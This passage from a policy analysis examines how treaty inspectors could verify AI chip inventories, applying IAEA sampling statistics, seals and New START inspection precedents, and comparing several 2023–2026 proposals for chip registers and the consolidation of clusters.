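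Other researchers have assumed larger quantities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. In a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, Baker calculates, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues, without calculating a sample size, that random audits would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips. This is right as long as the dangerous quantity stays in the thousands. If it falls, the number of checks will rise in proportion.

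The limit would also have to apply to a whole country, because a government could take 100 chips from each of ten sites. To guard against this, inspectors can sample every site as though all 1,000 chips were missing from it, which requires 300 checks per site. They would have a 74 percent chance of missing the theft at any one site, but only a 5 percent chance (0.74 to the tenth power) of missing it at all ten. If they skip some of the sites, the chance of missing the theft entirely rises above 5 percent.

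### Missing chips in whole racks or scattered

A random sample of 300 chips is equally likely to detect missing chips wherever they were, but it would be spread over about 270 racks, and technicians would have to interrupt work in each one. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 300 checks would take up 30,000 chip-days, or 0.08 percent of what the site could provide in a year. Even so, an operator would probably prefer inspectors to open a few racks and read every chip inside.

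Whether counting only a few racks in full is safe depends on how the thief distributed the theft. If the 1,000 missing chips came from 1,000 different racks, 72 percent of the racks would be incomplete, and counting two racks would reveal the theft with 92 percent probability. Counting three would raise that to 98 percent. But if the missing chips came from 14 whole racks, counting three racks would reveal the theft only 3 percent of the time.

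To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 14 false racks among 1,389, inspectors must open 267. They need to identify only one chip in each, because every chip in a false rack is missing. The IAEA handles similar cases, such as fuel assemblies in baskets, with two-stage sampling plans that set the number of containers to open and the number of items to check in each.

An operator who knows the sampling plan can remove chips in a pattern that defeats it, so the plan has to work against every pattern. Inspectors can achieve this by opening 300 racks at random and checking one randomly chosen chip in each, which gives a detection probability of at least 95 percent however the missing chips are arranged. Counting every chip in three racks is quicker, but it works only if the missing chips are spread across many racks.

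Inspectors could reduce the work by first walking past every rack to look for empty ones. An operator would then have to fill the 14 gaps with something that looked like a working rack, which would make the theft more expensive. Inspectors would still need the 300 checks to detect good imitations.

### Dividing the site by hall and model

The IAEA groups similar items into strata and samples each one separately. Its sampling plans assume that all items in a stratum originally contained the same mass of nuclear material (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*). The equivalent for chips is equal computing power, so each chip model should have its own stratum.

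Suppose the site has 60,000 H100s and 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and inspectors want to detect the loss of computing power equal to 1,000 H100s. The formula gives 180 checks among the H100s and 477 among the Rubins, or 657 in total. Inspectors who ignored the models and used the average computing power per chip would also make 657 checks, but only about 263 would fall on Rubins. An operator who stole 250 Rubins, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, would then face an 81 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. The stratified plan requires no more checks and removes the incentive to steal the most powerful chips.

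Dividing the site by hall lets inspectors stop all movement in one hall while the others keep working, and count a single hall completely if its sample reveals a problem. Spare chips and chips awaiting repair should form their own stratum, because they are easier to steal than installed chips and there should be few enough of them to check every one.

Sampling each stratum separately can slightly lower the chance of detection if someone steals from several strata. Krieger and colleagues give an example with two groups of fuel assemblies, each sampled to give a 90 percent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. When the thief took 2 kg from one group and 6 kg from the other, the chance of detection fell to 88 percent. Much of this drop comes from rounding to whole assemblies, since only a few contain 8 kg. With hundreds of chips per stratum, the effect would be negligible.

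### Checking in both directions

In a list-to-floor check, inspectors sample serial numbers from the operator's declared list, go to each chip's recorded position and see whether the chip is there. The sample can't include undeclared chips, even if the operator has installed 1,000 of them in 14 extra racks.

Inspectors can find undeclared chips with the floor-to-list check, in which they choose positions on the floor, identify the chips there and look them up in the list. If 1,000 of about 100,000 chips are undeclared, finding at least one takes roughly another 300 checks. The checks must also cover storerooms, repair benches and rooms that supposedly contain no chips. Baker proposes "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors count the chips in server rooms, read the identifiers of some of them and search areas that supposedly contain none. Baker also proposes checking the building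 against its declared layout to find secret rooms.

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's power draw with the amount expected from its declared chips. This helps detect large additions, but 14 extra racks would raise the site's computing load by only about 1 percent, an increase that ordinary changes in the workload could easily hide.

An operator could also move chips during the inspection. Baker recommends that inspectors watch the exits and examine anything leaving a room they haven't yet inspected. Because an operator could claim that a requested chip had just been shipped elsewhere, Baker would also require sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. In the IAEA's related system of mailbox declarations, operators send details of receipts and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can then compare the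 site with a list that the operator submitted before knowing about the visit.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a list-to-floor check that requires no site visit. The authorities would choose serial numbers at random and ask the owner to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. By the same formula, ten requests would have about a 10 percent chance of exposing the loss of 1,000 chips from a site of 100,000, and raising the chance to 95 percent would take 300 requests. The method is probably better as a deterrent across many owners than as a substitute for counting one large site.

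### Who draws the random numbers

The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be chosen. If the operator draws the sample, it can avoid the places where chips are missing, but if the inspectors draw it alone, the operator may suspect them of using the inspection to examine a particular customer's machines. A standard solution is for each side to commit to a secret number, for example by sealing it in an envelope. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to seed a published random-number program. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other can't control the result.

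The operator must hand over the final list before inspectors draw the sample. Otherwise, it could correct the entries for the selected chips. The operator should also learn the selected positions as late as possible. Inspectors could reveal them one hall at a time, after posting someone at the doors.

Picking chips at regular intervals from the list is simpler but risky. To check 300 of 100,000 chips, inspectors might take every 333rd entry. If the list runs rack by rack, they would only ever check eight of the 72 positions in a rack. An operator who knew the starting point could empty the other 64 positions in every rack without being caught.

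### When a check fails to recognize a false chip

All of these figures hold only if inspectors recognize every false chip they check. Detection requires both selecting a false item and identifying it as false, and the IAEA treats the probabilities of these two steps separately. If an inspector who checks a false chip recognizes it with probability q, the chance of missing the whole theft is about (1 − qn/N)^d.

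| Chips missing or false | Checks | Detection if every check works | Detection if half the checks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 2,952 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 25,887 | 95% | 75% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% | 48% |

Doubling the number of checks restores 95 percent detection in the first three rows. Reaching 95 percent is impossible for a single false chip, because even checking the whole site would give only a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

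The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. A good forgery may pass the same check every time, and then a larger sample doesn't help. If inspectors only read labels, an operator with convincing replicas and copied labels, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, could pass a check of all 100,000 chips. Testing 300 chips by a method that is hard to defeat, such as cryptographic attestation, would be better than reading the labels on 30,000.

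### Clerical errors and false alarms

A sample will also find mistakes. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that, for nuclear items, an alarm occurs when the declared and measured values differ by more than a set threshold. Inspectors can set that threshold high enough to make false alarms rare. They can't do this with serial numbers, which either match or don't.

If one entry in 1,000 is wrong, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one error. If one entry in 100 is wrong, the chance is 95 percent, the same as the chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1,000 were gone. A mismatch should therefore start an investigation rather than count as proof of diversion. The IAEA calls such a mismatch a discrepancy and may conclude that material is missing if nobody can explain it.

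Most clerical errors should be easy to explain. If a technician swapped two chips and forgot to update the list, each will turn up in the other's position. If a clerk miscopied a digit, the chip's serial number will differ from the listed one by that digit, and purchase records should confirm which is correct. An operator cannot produce a stolen chip, so it should have to show inspectors the actual chip whenever it attributes a discrepancy to a clerical error.

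Operators have an incentive to keep careless records if inspectors routinely excuse errors. To counter this, the operator could compare its list with a full software readout and correct the list shortly before each count. Inspectors should also receive the corrections, because a sudden batch of them might conceal a theft.

If some discrepancies remain unexplained, the sample gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. Two unexplained discrepancies in a sample of 300 chips suggest a loss of about 670, but the true figure could plausibly be from 80 to 2,400. The IAEA draws an additional sample when it finds defects. For chips, a full count of the affected hall may be better, since it would also identify the missing chips by serial number.

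### Seals on racks that need repairs

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent entry. The IAEA uses single-use passive seals and battery-powered active seals that record each opening and closing. Inspectors must examine the container as well as the seal, because a technician could get into a rack with a sealed door by removing the side panel.

Nuclear inspectors often seal items that nobody needs to touch for months or years, but chips in working racks fail and have to be replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a fleet in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, technicians at the hypothetical site would have to open about 28 percent of the racks, or 385 racks, at least once a year just to replace chips. At ten times that rate, they would have to open 96 percent. Replacing failed cables, pumps and power supplies would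 mean opening more.

Sealing individual trays would limit the effect of each repair. But with 18 compute trays per rack, the site would need about 25,000 seals, nearly as many as the roughly 27,900 that IAEA inspectors verified worldwide in 2021.

Active seals on whole racks are more practical. Technicians could open a rack whenever necessary, and inspectors would compare the seal's record with the repair log. At the lower repair rate, about 1,004 racks would remain closed all year. Inspectors would then need to check 83 chips in the opened racks and 194 seals on the others, instead of 300 chips across the site. Sealing racks would save time only if checking a seal were much quicker than checking a chip, and would be pointless if technicians opened nearly every rack.

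Seals work better on spare chips, racks awaiting installation and old equipment awaiting disposal. Inspectors should check these chips thoroughly before sealing them, as they do with spent fuel before it goes into storage casks, where it is harder to reach. In working halls, cameras at the doors and loading docks would interfere with repairs less than seals would. Avellar and Grunewald describe a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across a virtual boundary. Around a storeroom, it could alert inspectors to any unexpected entry. In a busy hall, technicians would trigger it every day, and inspectors would still have to match each alert with a repair record.

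## New START: matching numbered missiles to an exchanged database

The closest working precedent for a chip inventory is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Like chips, the missiles and bombers it covered were expensive, separate objects with serial numbers. Each country gave the other a list of them, reported changes to the list and let the other's inspectors compare it with what was on the bases.

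The treaty limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that holds a missile.

### Identifiers, lists and notices

Each government marked its own missiles and bombers with permanent unique identifiers, using any method it liked. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* specified where the identifiers went. Because some missiles travel in pieces, the identifier had to be on the first stage, the large motor at the bottom, with a copy on the canister or container around it. For a missile in a silo or submarine, the host country put another copy on or near the launcher. The earlier START treaty of 1991 required identifiers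 only on missiles for mobile launchers, according to the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. Those missiles were presumably the hardest to track, and chips have more in common with them than with missiles in silos.

The identifiers did little to prevent forgery because the inspected country made them itself and inspectors often read only a copy. A government could have put the same number on two missiles and hoped that inspectors would never see both. Negotiators could accept this because missiles are large and countries watch for them by satellite, but chip inspectors would have less other evidence to rely on.

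Every six months the governments exchanged a full database of their forces, and between exchanges they sent notices of changes. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed", and their government had to notify the other side within five days. A government had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the move by satellite. Each country also reported eliminations and conversions, such as altering a bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Either side could calculate the other's book inventory by applying the notices to the last database.

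One of the treaty's counting rules would be a mistake for chips. The treaty counted a launch canister as containing a missile from the time it left the factory until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination. This suited a treaty that set a ceiling, because any error overstated the stock. If chip inspectors presumed every server casing was full, they would miss chips that had been removed.

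### One inspection, step by step

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were Type Two, at places such as storage, repair and elimination sites. The 1991 treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one of the new inspections could gather information that had previously required two.

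A Type One inspection of a silo base began at an agreed airport. The inspectors had up to four hours after landing to name the base, and the hosts then had one hour to freeze it. During the freeze, no missile, first stage or mobile launcher could leave, nor could any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Closed silo doors had to stay closed, and crews could not start removing missiles or warheads. Emergency work was exempt.

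When the inspectors reached the base, their escorts gave them current data on the missiles there, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The inspectors checked the base against these figures, so a database that was several months old did not cause false alarms. They also had a scale diagram of the site showing its boundaries, buildings, and road and rail exits.

The inspectors then chose a deployed missile. The freeze continued for that missile until they arrived at its silo, but ended for everything else. To confirm that they were at the right silo, they compared its declared coordinates with a satellite navigation reading. The two had to agree within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 meters in the north-south direction. The hosts supplied the receiver, but the inspectors had tested it at the airport and sealed it in a case.

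The inspectors then counted the warheads. Each inspector could look at the front of the missile for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five meters away. The hosts could cover each warhead to conceal its design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the hosts said that another object on the missile was not nuclear, they could use a neutron detector to prove it. The reading could not exceed the average background count plus four times its square root, so the limit for a background of 100 counts was 140. Random variation would almost never push the reading for a harmless object over that limit. Data center operators would probably want a similar arrangement that let inspectors identify the chips in a tray without studying the rest of the hardware.

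Each such visit tested the warhead figure for only one missile. Russia declared 527 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2018. If it had falsified the figures for 26 of them, ten random checks would have had about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the 26. If those figures had stayed false for four years, 40 checks would have raised the chance to about 86 percent.

Inspectors checked identifiers more thoroughly. They could read the number of the chosen missile and of every non-deployed missile at the site when the freeze began. On Type Two visits, they could read the numbers of non-deployed and eliminated missiles.

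The inspectors recorded discrepancies in a report, and the escorts could add their own comments. If a silo's coordinates didn't match, for example, the inspectors noted this and continued. When they asked for a photograph of something in dispute, an escort took it and both sides signed the print. The governments then discussed unresolved questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was made up of officials from the two countries and had no neutral member to rule on disputes.

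### Proving that a missile is gone

A missile remained in the count until its owner eliminated it by an agreed method and notified the other side. Inspectors could then visit the elimination site, read the identifiers on the destroyed missiles and compare the number and type of missiles with the declaration. Once inspectors named the site, the hosts could not remove the remains. For a destroyed silo, inspectors checked the coordinates and looked at what was left.

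This would work well for chips because it would expose false scrapping records. An operator could keep its scrapped chips in a locked room, with their serial numbers still legible, until inspectors had read the numbers and watched the chips being crushed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies the same principle to broken chips.

### How the system broke down

For nine years both governments used the system as fully as they could. The Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections by February 2018, equal to the maximum of 36 a year for seven years. By 2020 the two sides had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notices, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

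The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections that year, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred them, citing the travel restrictions it faced under sanctions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia postponed a meeting of the consultative commission that November, which closed the treaty's own channel for settling the dispute. President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia stopped sending notices on February 28. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but responded in kind, withholding its own database update and its notices on the status and location of its forces. It kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the State Department (2023).

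In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries observe the main limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future deal.

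Those six months produced little. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which falls far short of new limits or inspections (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

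### What the list was worth without visits

The two governments kept exchanging the database for almost three years after inspections stopped. They were still exchanging notices in March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. Each could check whether the other's notices agreed with its next database, and whether satellite images showed a missile leaving the factory at the time given in a notice. A government that wanted to lie had to keep a long series of records consistent with one another and with what was visible from space.

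However, satellites could not read an identifier or count the warheads inside a missile. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* explained in 2012 that the data gave a very detailed picture and that inspections let each side confirm it. Without inspections, neither side could confirm the details that satellites couldn't show.

The list also began to age after February 2023. The last full exchange was in September 2022, so the list was almost three and a half years old when the treaty expired. An old missile list is still useful because silos don't move and a missile can stay in service for decades. A chip list would go out of date much faster. If a data center replaced its chips steadily over five years, about two-thirds of the entries would be obsolete after the same interval. The old list would mainly help investigators trace a chip that turned up somewhere else,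 by showing where its owner had last declared it.

### From missiles to chips

New START inventories are much smaller than a large data center's chip inventory. In February 2018 Russia declared 779 launchers and bombers and the United States declared 800. The table compares these totals with the inventory of the hypothetical 100-megawatt site from earlier, assuming its operator replaces a fifth of the chips each year.

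| | New START | One data center |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,579 launchers and bombers in two countries | 40,000 chips |
| Changes to report each year | Just over 2,000 notices | 8,000 departures and 8,000 arrivals |
| Changes waiting to be reported, with a five-day deadline | About 30 | About 220 |
| What a freeze must stop | Anything large enough to hold a missile's first stage | Anything large enough to hold a chip, such as a backpack |

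Prompt notification is still feasible at this scale, because operators usually install and retire chips in bulk. If each notice listed the serial numbers of a full rack of 72 chips, the site would send fewer than 250 notices a year, plus others for individual repairs. Inspectors should also get an up-to-date list on arrival, as they did under New START.

A freeze would disrupt a data center less in one respect, because the chips could keep computing while technicians stopped moving hardware. But guards would have to search everyone who left. The hour that New START allowed before the freeze would be far too long, because a few technicians could carry out dozens of chips unnoticed in that time. Crews can't do much with a missile in an hour, and satellites might see them try. Chip inspectors would need cameras already running at the exits, or the right to wait until they reached a site's gate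 before naming it.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had a stronger safeguard than New START's 48-hour notice. About 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Because satellites can't follow chips, a permanent post at the chip factory's gate would be more useful than a notice.

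New START also had only two parties, each of which owned everything on its list and could retaliate if the other stopped cooperating. A chip agreement would probably involve more countries, as well as companies that house equipment for foreign customers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in a database of 33 arms control treaties that bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about 47 percent of the time. They recommend a new organization for AI that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with site visits as a backup.

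Remote monitoring would have helped in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home but both governments were still cooperating. It would probably have ended in 2023, because a government willing to stop sending notices can also disconnect a camera, although the other side would at least know the hour the feed stopped.

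## Proposals for chip inventories in AI treaties, 2023 to 2026

No treaty has covered AI chips, but researchers have been designing inventories for one since 2023. They agree on the basic method, a central list that inspectors check against the machines, but not on how small a hidden stock of chips inspectors must be able to find. That threshold affects who has to declare chips, how many checks are enough and how often the list needs updating.

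### From a directory of owners to a register of chips

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners and random checks of the chips, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock for a forbidden training run. Baker's paper that year added inspections of server rooms and searches for undeclared ones. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed cataloguing chips by identifier.

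Scher and Thiergart combined these ideas into one procedure. Each country reports where its AI data centers are, identifies and counts the chips in them, and sends the results to a central regulator. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. When a chip is sold, the registry records the new owner. Scher and Thiergart rate both the registry and the physical count as highly feasible within a year if governments let inspectors in. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years.

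An operator could move chips out the day after an inspection. If that is a concern, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras pointed at the chips, preferably installed by the inspectors, and joint monitoring of everything that passes through the doors. They think data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough at the perimeter if both sides could monitor them. These measures would give a server hall the same continuity of knowledge that the IAEA maintains at nuclear stores.

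### Comparing electricity use with the declared chips

Power accounting compares the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should draw. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone need about 7 megawatts. Assuming the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling bring the total to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the site should draw about 15 megawatts at full load.

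If the meter shows 18 megawatts, that is 3 megawatts more than the 10,000 declared chips can draw. The excess could power another 2,000 H100s, so inspectors would have good reason to search the building. A reading of 12 megawatts is much harder to interpret, because it would fit either a site with 8,000 chips at full load and 2,000 missing or one with all 10,000 chips running at 80 percent of full power.

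Inspectors could resolve this by asking the operator to run a demanding calculation on every chip for an hour. If 2,000 chips were missing, the site should draw 3 megawatts less than expected. However, the operator could make up the difference with electric heaters, which cost far less than H100s. Inspectors should also check the results of the calculation and whether they arrived on time.

The method is also imprecise. A chip's power draw varies with its workload, and an error of 5 percent in the expected power is 750 kilowatts, enough to power 500 chips. To check what chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector measure the power draw while reviewing the code, then use that measurement as a baseline for later readings. The same baseline would improve the estimate for a whole site if the operator kept running the same kind of work.

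More meters would also help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes sensors that could be attached to existing equipment. One sensor per chip would give the smallest errors, but the world's data centers would need millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. In a rack with 32 H100s, a missing chip would lower the power draw at full load by about 3 percent. A good meter could probably detect that drop if the other 31 chips were running a known task.

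Power accounting is weak evidence that every declared chip is still at the data center, and it can't detect unpowered spare chips in a storeroom.

### Tracing chips from the factory

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors take random samples of AI chips and verify the location and owner of each one, from manufacture until destruction, to ensure that nobody has assembled a large number of chips in an undeclared data center. Chip counts and power meters at declared sites cannot detect chips that never arrived there.

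Inspectors could pick a serial number from the factory's records and follow the recorded handovers from chip maker to server maker to buyer. They would then go to the chip's last recorded location and identify it. If the owner had scrapped the chip, the inspectors would ask for proof that it was destroyed. Baker and colleagues suggest supporting these inspections with cameras and hard-to-forge identifiers.

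The sample can be small compared with the number of chips produced. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, tracing about 600 of 2 million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 10,000, and tracing about 6,000 would give the same chance of detecting a loss of 1,000. Each check would be slower than one in a server hall, because 600 chips might be spread over hundreds of sites in many countries. If the records were out of date for one chip in 100, a sample of 600 would also include about six honest mistakes for inspectors to investigate.

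Baker and colleagues consider exempting owners of small quantities of chips. This would spare universities and small companies, but smugglers could exploit it. If the exemption covered up to 16 chips per owner, someone could collect 10,000 chips through 625 front companies. Inspectors would need to visit at least some exempt buyers to confirm that they exist and still have their chips.

Baker and colleagues consider a registry of individual chips useful but not strictly necessary. For chain-of-custody sampling, however, inspectors need a list to draw the sample from, and it should not come from the people they are inspecting. Factory records would serve as that list for new chips. For chips already in use, Baker and colleagues say only that verification would be challenging and that inspectors might be able to establish the location and owner of many of them afterward.

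### A draft treaty with a register due in 120 days

Scher and colleagues would deal with existing chips right away, even if new chips will soon greatly outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. By their figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit for a training run, 10^24 operations, in under three hours.

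The draft refers to a group of chips that must be declared as a "covered chip cluster" (CCC) and to the inspectorate as the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). These are its main rules for an inventory:

| Article | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| II(16) | "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" | Sets the size at which a group of chips must be declared |
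| V(3) | "locates, inventories, and consolidates all CCCs into facilities declared to the CTB" | Each country must do this within 120 days |
| V(5) | "an updated and accurate register no later than every 90 days" | Sets the schedule after the first register, which is also due within 120 days |
| V(6) | "no less than 14 days before the planned transfer" | Gives the inspectorate notice of each move, which it must approve |
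| V(7) | "continue to be treated as functional chips" | Keeps broken and surplus chips in the count until their certified destruction |
| VI(1) | "immediately tracked and monitored until they are installed in declared CCCs" | Covers new chips from the factory onward |

The arithmetic behind the threshold is consistent. The draft lists one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have a total of 15,824 trillion operations per second and 1,280 gigabytes. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit if the final treaty counted them as AI chips.

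Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. Few individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Using optimistic assumptions, they calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which training runs would need approval, and two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

The threshold of 16 H100s might have to fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for single chips. This is one reason the draft also restricts AI research. The head of the inspectorate could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless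 the treaty's governing council approved it.

A register updated every 90 days is too slow to catch a forbidden training run. By the draft's figures, about 130 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 90 days, so an operator who removed them just after one update could finish before the next. A thousand H100s would need 12 days, less than the notice period for a legal transfer. The draft therefore relies on continuous monitoring inside declared sites, by inspectors, cameras or other means, and the register mainly provides a baseline for that monitoring.

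The transfer rule also needs work because it applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum number. A data center would have to give two weeks' notice before sending a single failed chip back to its maker, and a shop would have to do the same before delivering one card. The commentary on the same article describes a milder rule, under which governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips but explicitly would not have to register all of them. Negotiators would have to choose between the two. A sensible compromise would be to let monitored sites report routine repairs in batches, and to require advance approval only for larger shipments or moves to a new site.

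### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and Thiergart thought moving chips into a small number of data centers might be useful, and Scher and colleagues would require it. Owners would still own their chips and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do, but the chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the inspectorate could require it to consolidate them further.

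Under an appendix to the draft, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would get monitoring equipment and keep their chips unless the site could not be made secure. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move. The appendix gives no general rule for clusters in between. Governments could buy the chips, pay owners to move them or offer cheap electricity at the new site. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use somewhere else.

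The appendix describes the work in stages:

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time for one such cluster to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days or less |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days or less |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days or less |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | Two years or less |

This order makes sense because the largest clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. They also hold most of the chips, so inspectors would be monitoring most chips long before they had found most clusters. But the appendix's schedule contradicts the treaty text, which requires every covered cluster to be registered and consolidated within 120 days. Honest governments following the schedule would miss that deadline for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, and other countries could not tell whether a late declaration was due to slow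 administration or concealment. The appendix's schedule is more realistic, and the treaty should adopt it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, but smaller sites would have weeks or months of warning. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring all owners to declare their chips at once and staging only the inspections and moves. Sales records would help them find owners who had declared nothing.

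Splitting a large stock of chips into small groups is another way to evade the rule. A thousand H100s would make 63 groups of 16 or fewer, each small enough to stay outside a monitored site. The draft forbids governments from splitting clusters for this purpose and treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work together over a network. However, an inspector who finds 16 chips in one location can't tell from that location alone whether they are part of a larger stock.

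Consolidation would make counting much cheaper, because 100,000 chips at one site need one set of guarded doors, while the same chips spread evenly across 1,000 sites would need 1,000 sets. Consolidation would also make a country's chips easier for others to disable. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the threat would discourage governments from breaking the treaty. A government that feared attack for other reasons would presumably see this vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

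### Company secrets, military sites and theft

An inventory reveals how many chips a company has, which chip models it uses and where the chips are. Competitors would like to know this, but Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing, which could expose a developer's AI models and algorithms. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code. This argument is good for a plain count but weaker for the register in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would also describe the connections between chips and so reveal how a company builds its training clusters. Inspectors need to know the connections to decide whether separate groups of chips form one cluster, but they could examine the connections on site without recording them in a central file.

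The draft requires its inspectorate to protect commercial and state secrets, as the IAEA must, but also provides that the inspectorate "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The two governments want to verify compliance themselves and might not join without this provision. Every other country would have to give the American and Chinese governments a full list of its AI chips, updated every 90 days.

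A sealed list could limit the exposure. The operator would give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each row, which fixes the contents without revealing them, and would reveal only the rows that inspectors selected. The fingerprints would have to include a secret random number, because NVIDIA's serial numbers can be as short as 13 digits and a single modern GPU could try all 10 trillion possibilities in less than an hour. If each row had a different secret, inspectors would need a trusted computer to check whether two sites had claimed the same chip, because they could not tell by comparing fingerprints. Baker and colleagues suggest using confidentiality-preserving technology for ownership declarations as well as for more sensitive data.

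Military and intelligence agencies have a stronger reason to object, because even the existence of a site may be secret. Scher and colleagues would let the inspectorate use more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities, with "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". They acknowledge that other countries might consider this unfair. The draft exempts no site from the register, so a military cluster above the threshold would still have to be declared. But if inspectors can't count the chips there properly, a government could hide chips from elsewhere at the site, or claim that missing chips were there. Counting at the gate might be an acceptable substitute, since inspectors would identify every chip that entered or left without seeing the hall.

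A register of data centers could also serve as a target list in a war. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk, and that governments could rely on deterrence and physical protection. The comparison is reasonable for large data centers, which satellites can see and newspapers write about, but less convincing for small sites, which an enemy might not otherwise find.

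The list would also be valuable to ordinary thieves, because it would give the building, rack and model of every chip. The proposals address theft mainly through physical security at the data center, which would also have to protect the list. A stolen copy of the central register would be less useful if the register held only site totals and serial numbers and exact rack positions stayed at the site.

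### How many missing chips are too many

The proposals differ most in the size of the violation that inspectors have to detect:

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the list | A central regulator | Left open; a chip registry is optional | The treaty's inspectorate |
| What is counted | Chips in declared data centers | Chips from manufacture to destruction | Chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
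| Full count or sample | Full count by the country, random sample by inspectors | Random sample | Full register by the country; no sample size for inspectors |
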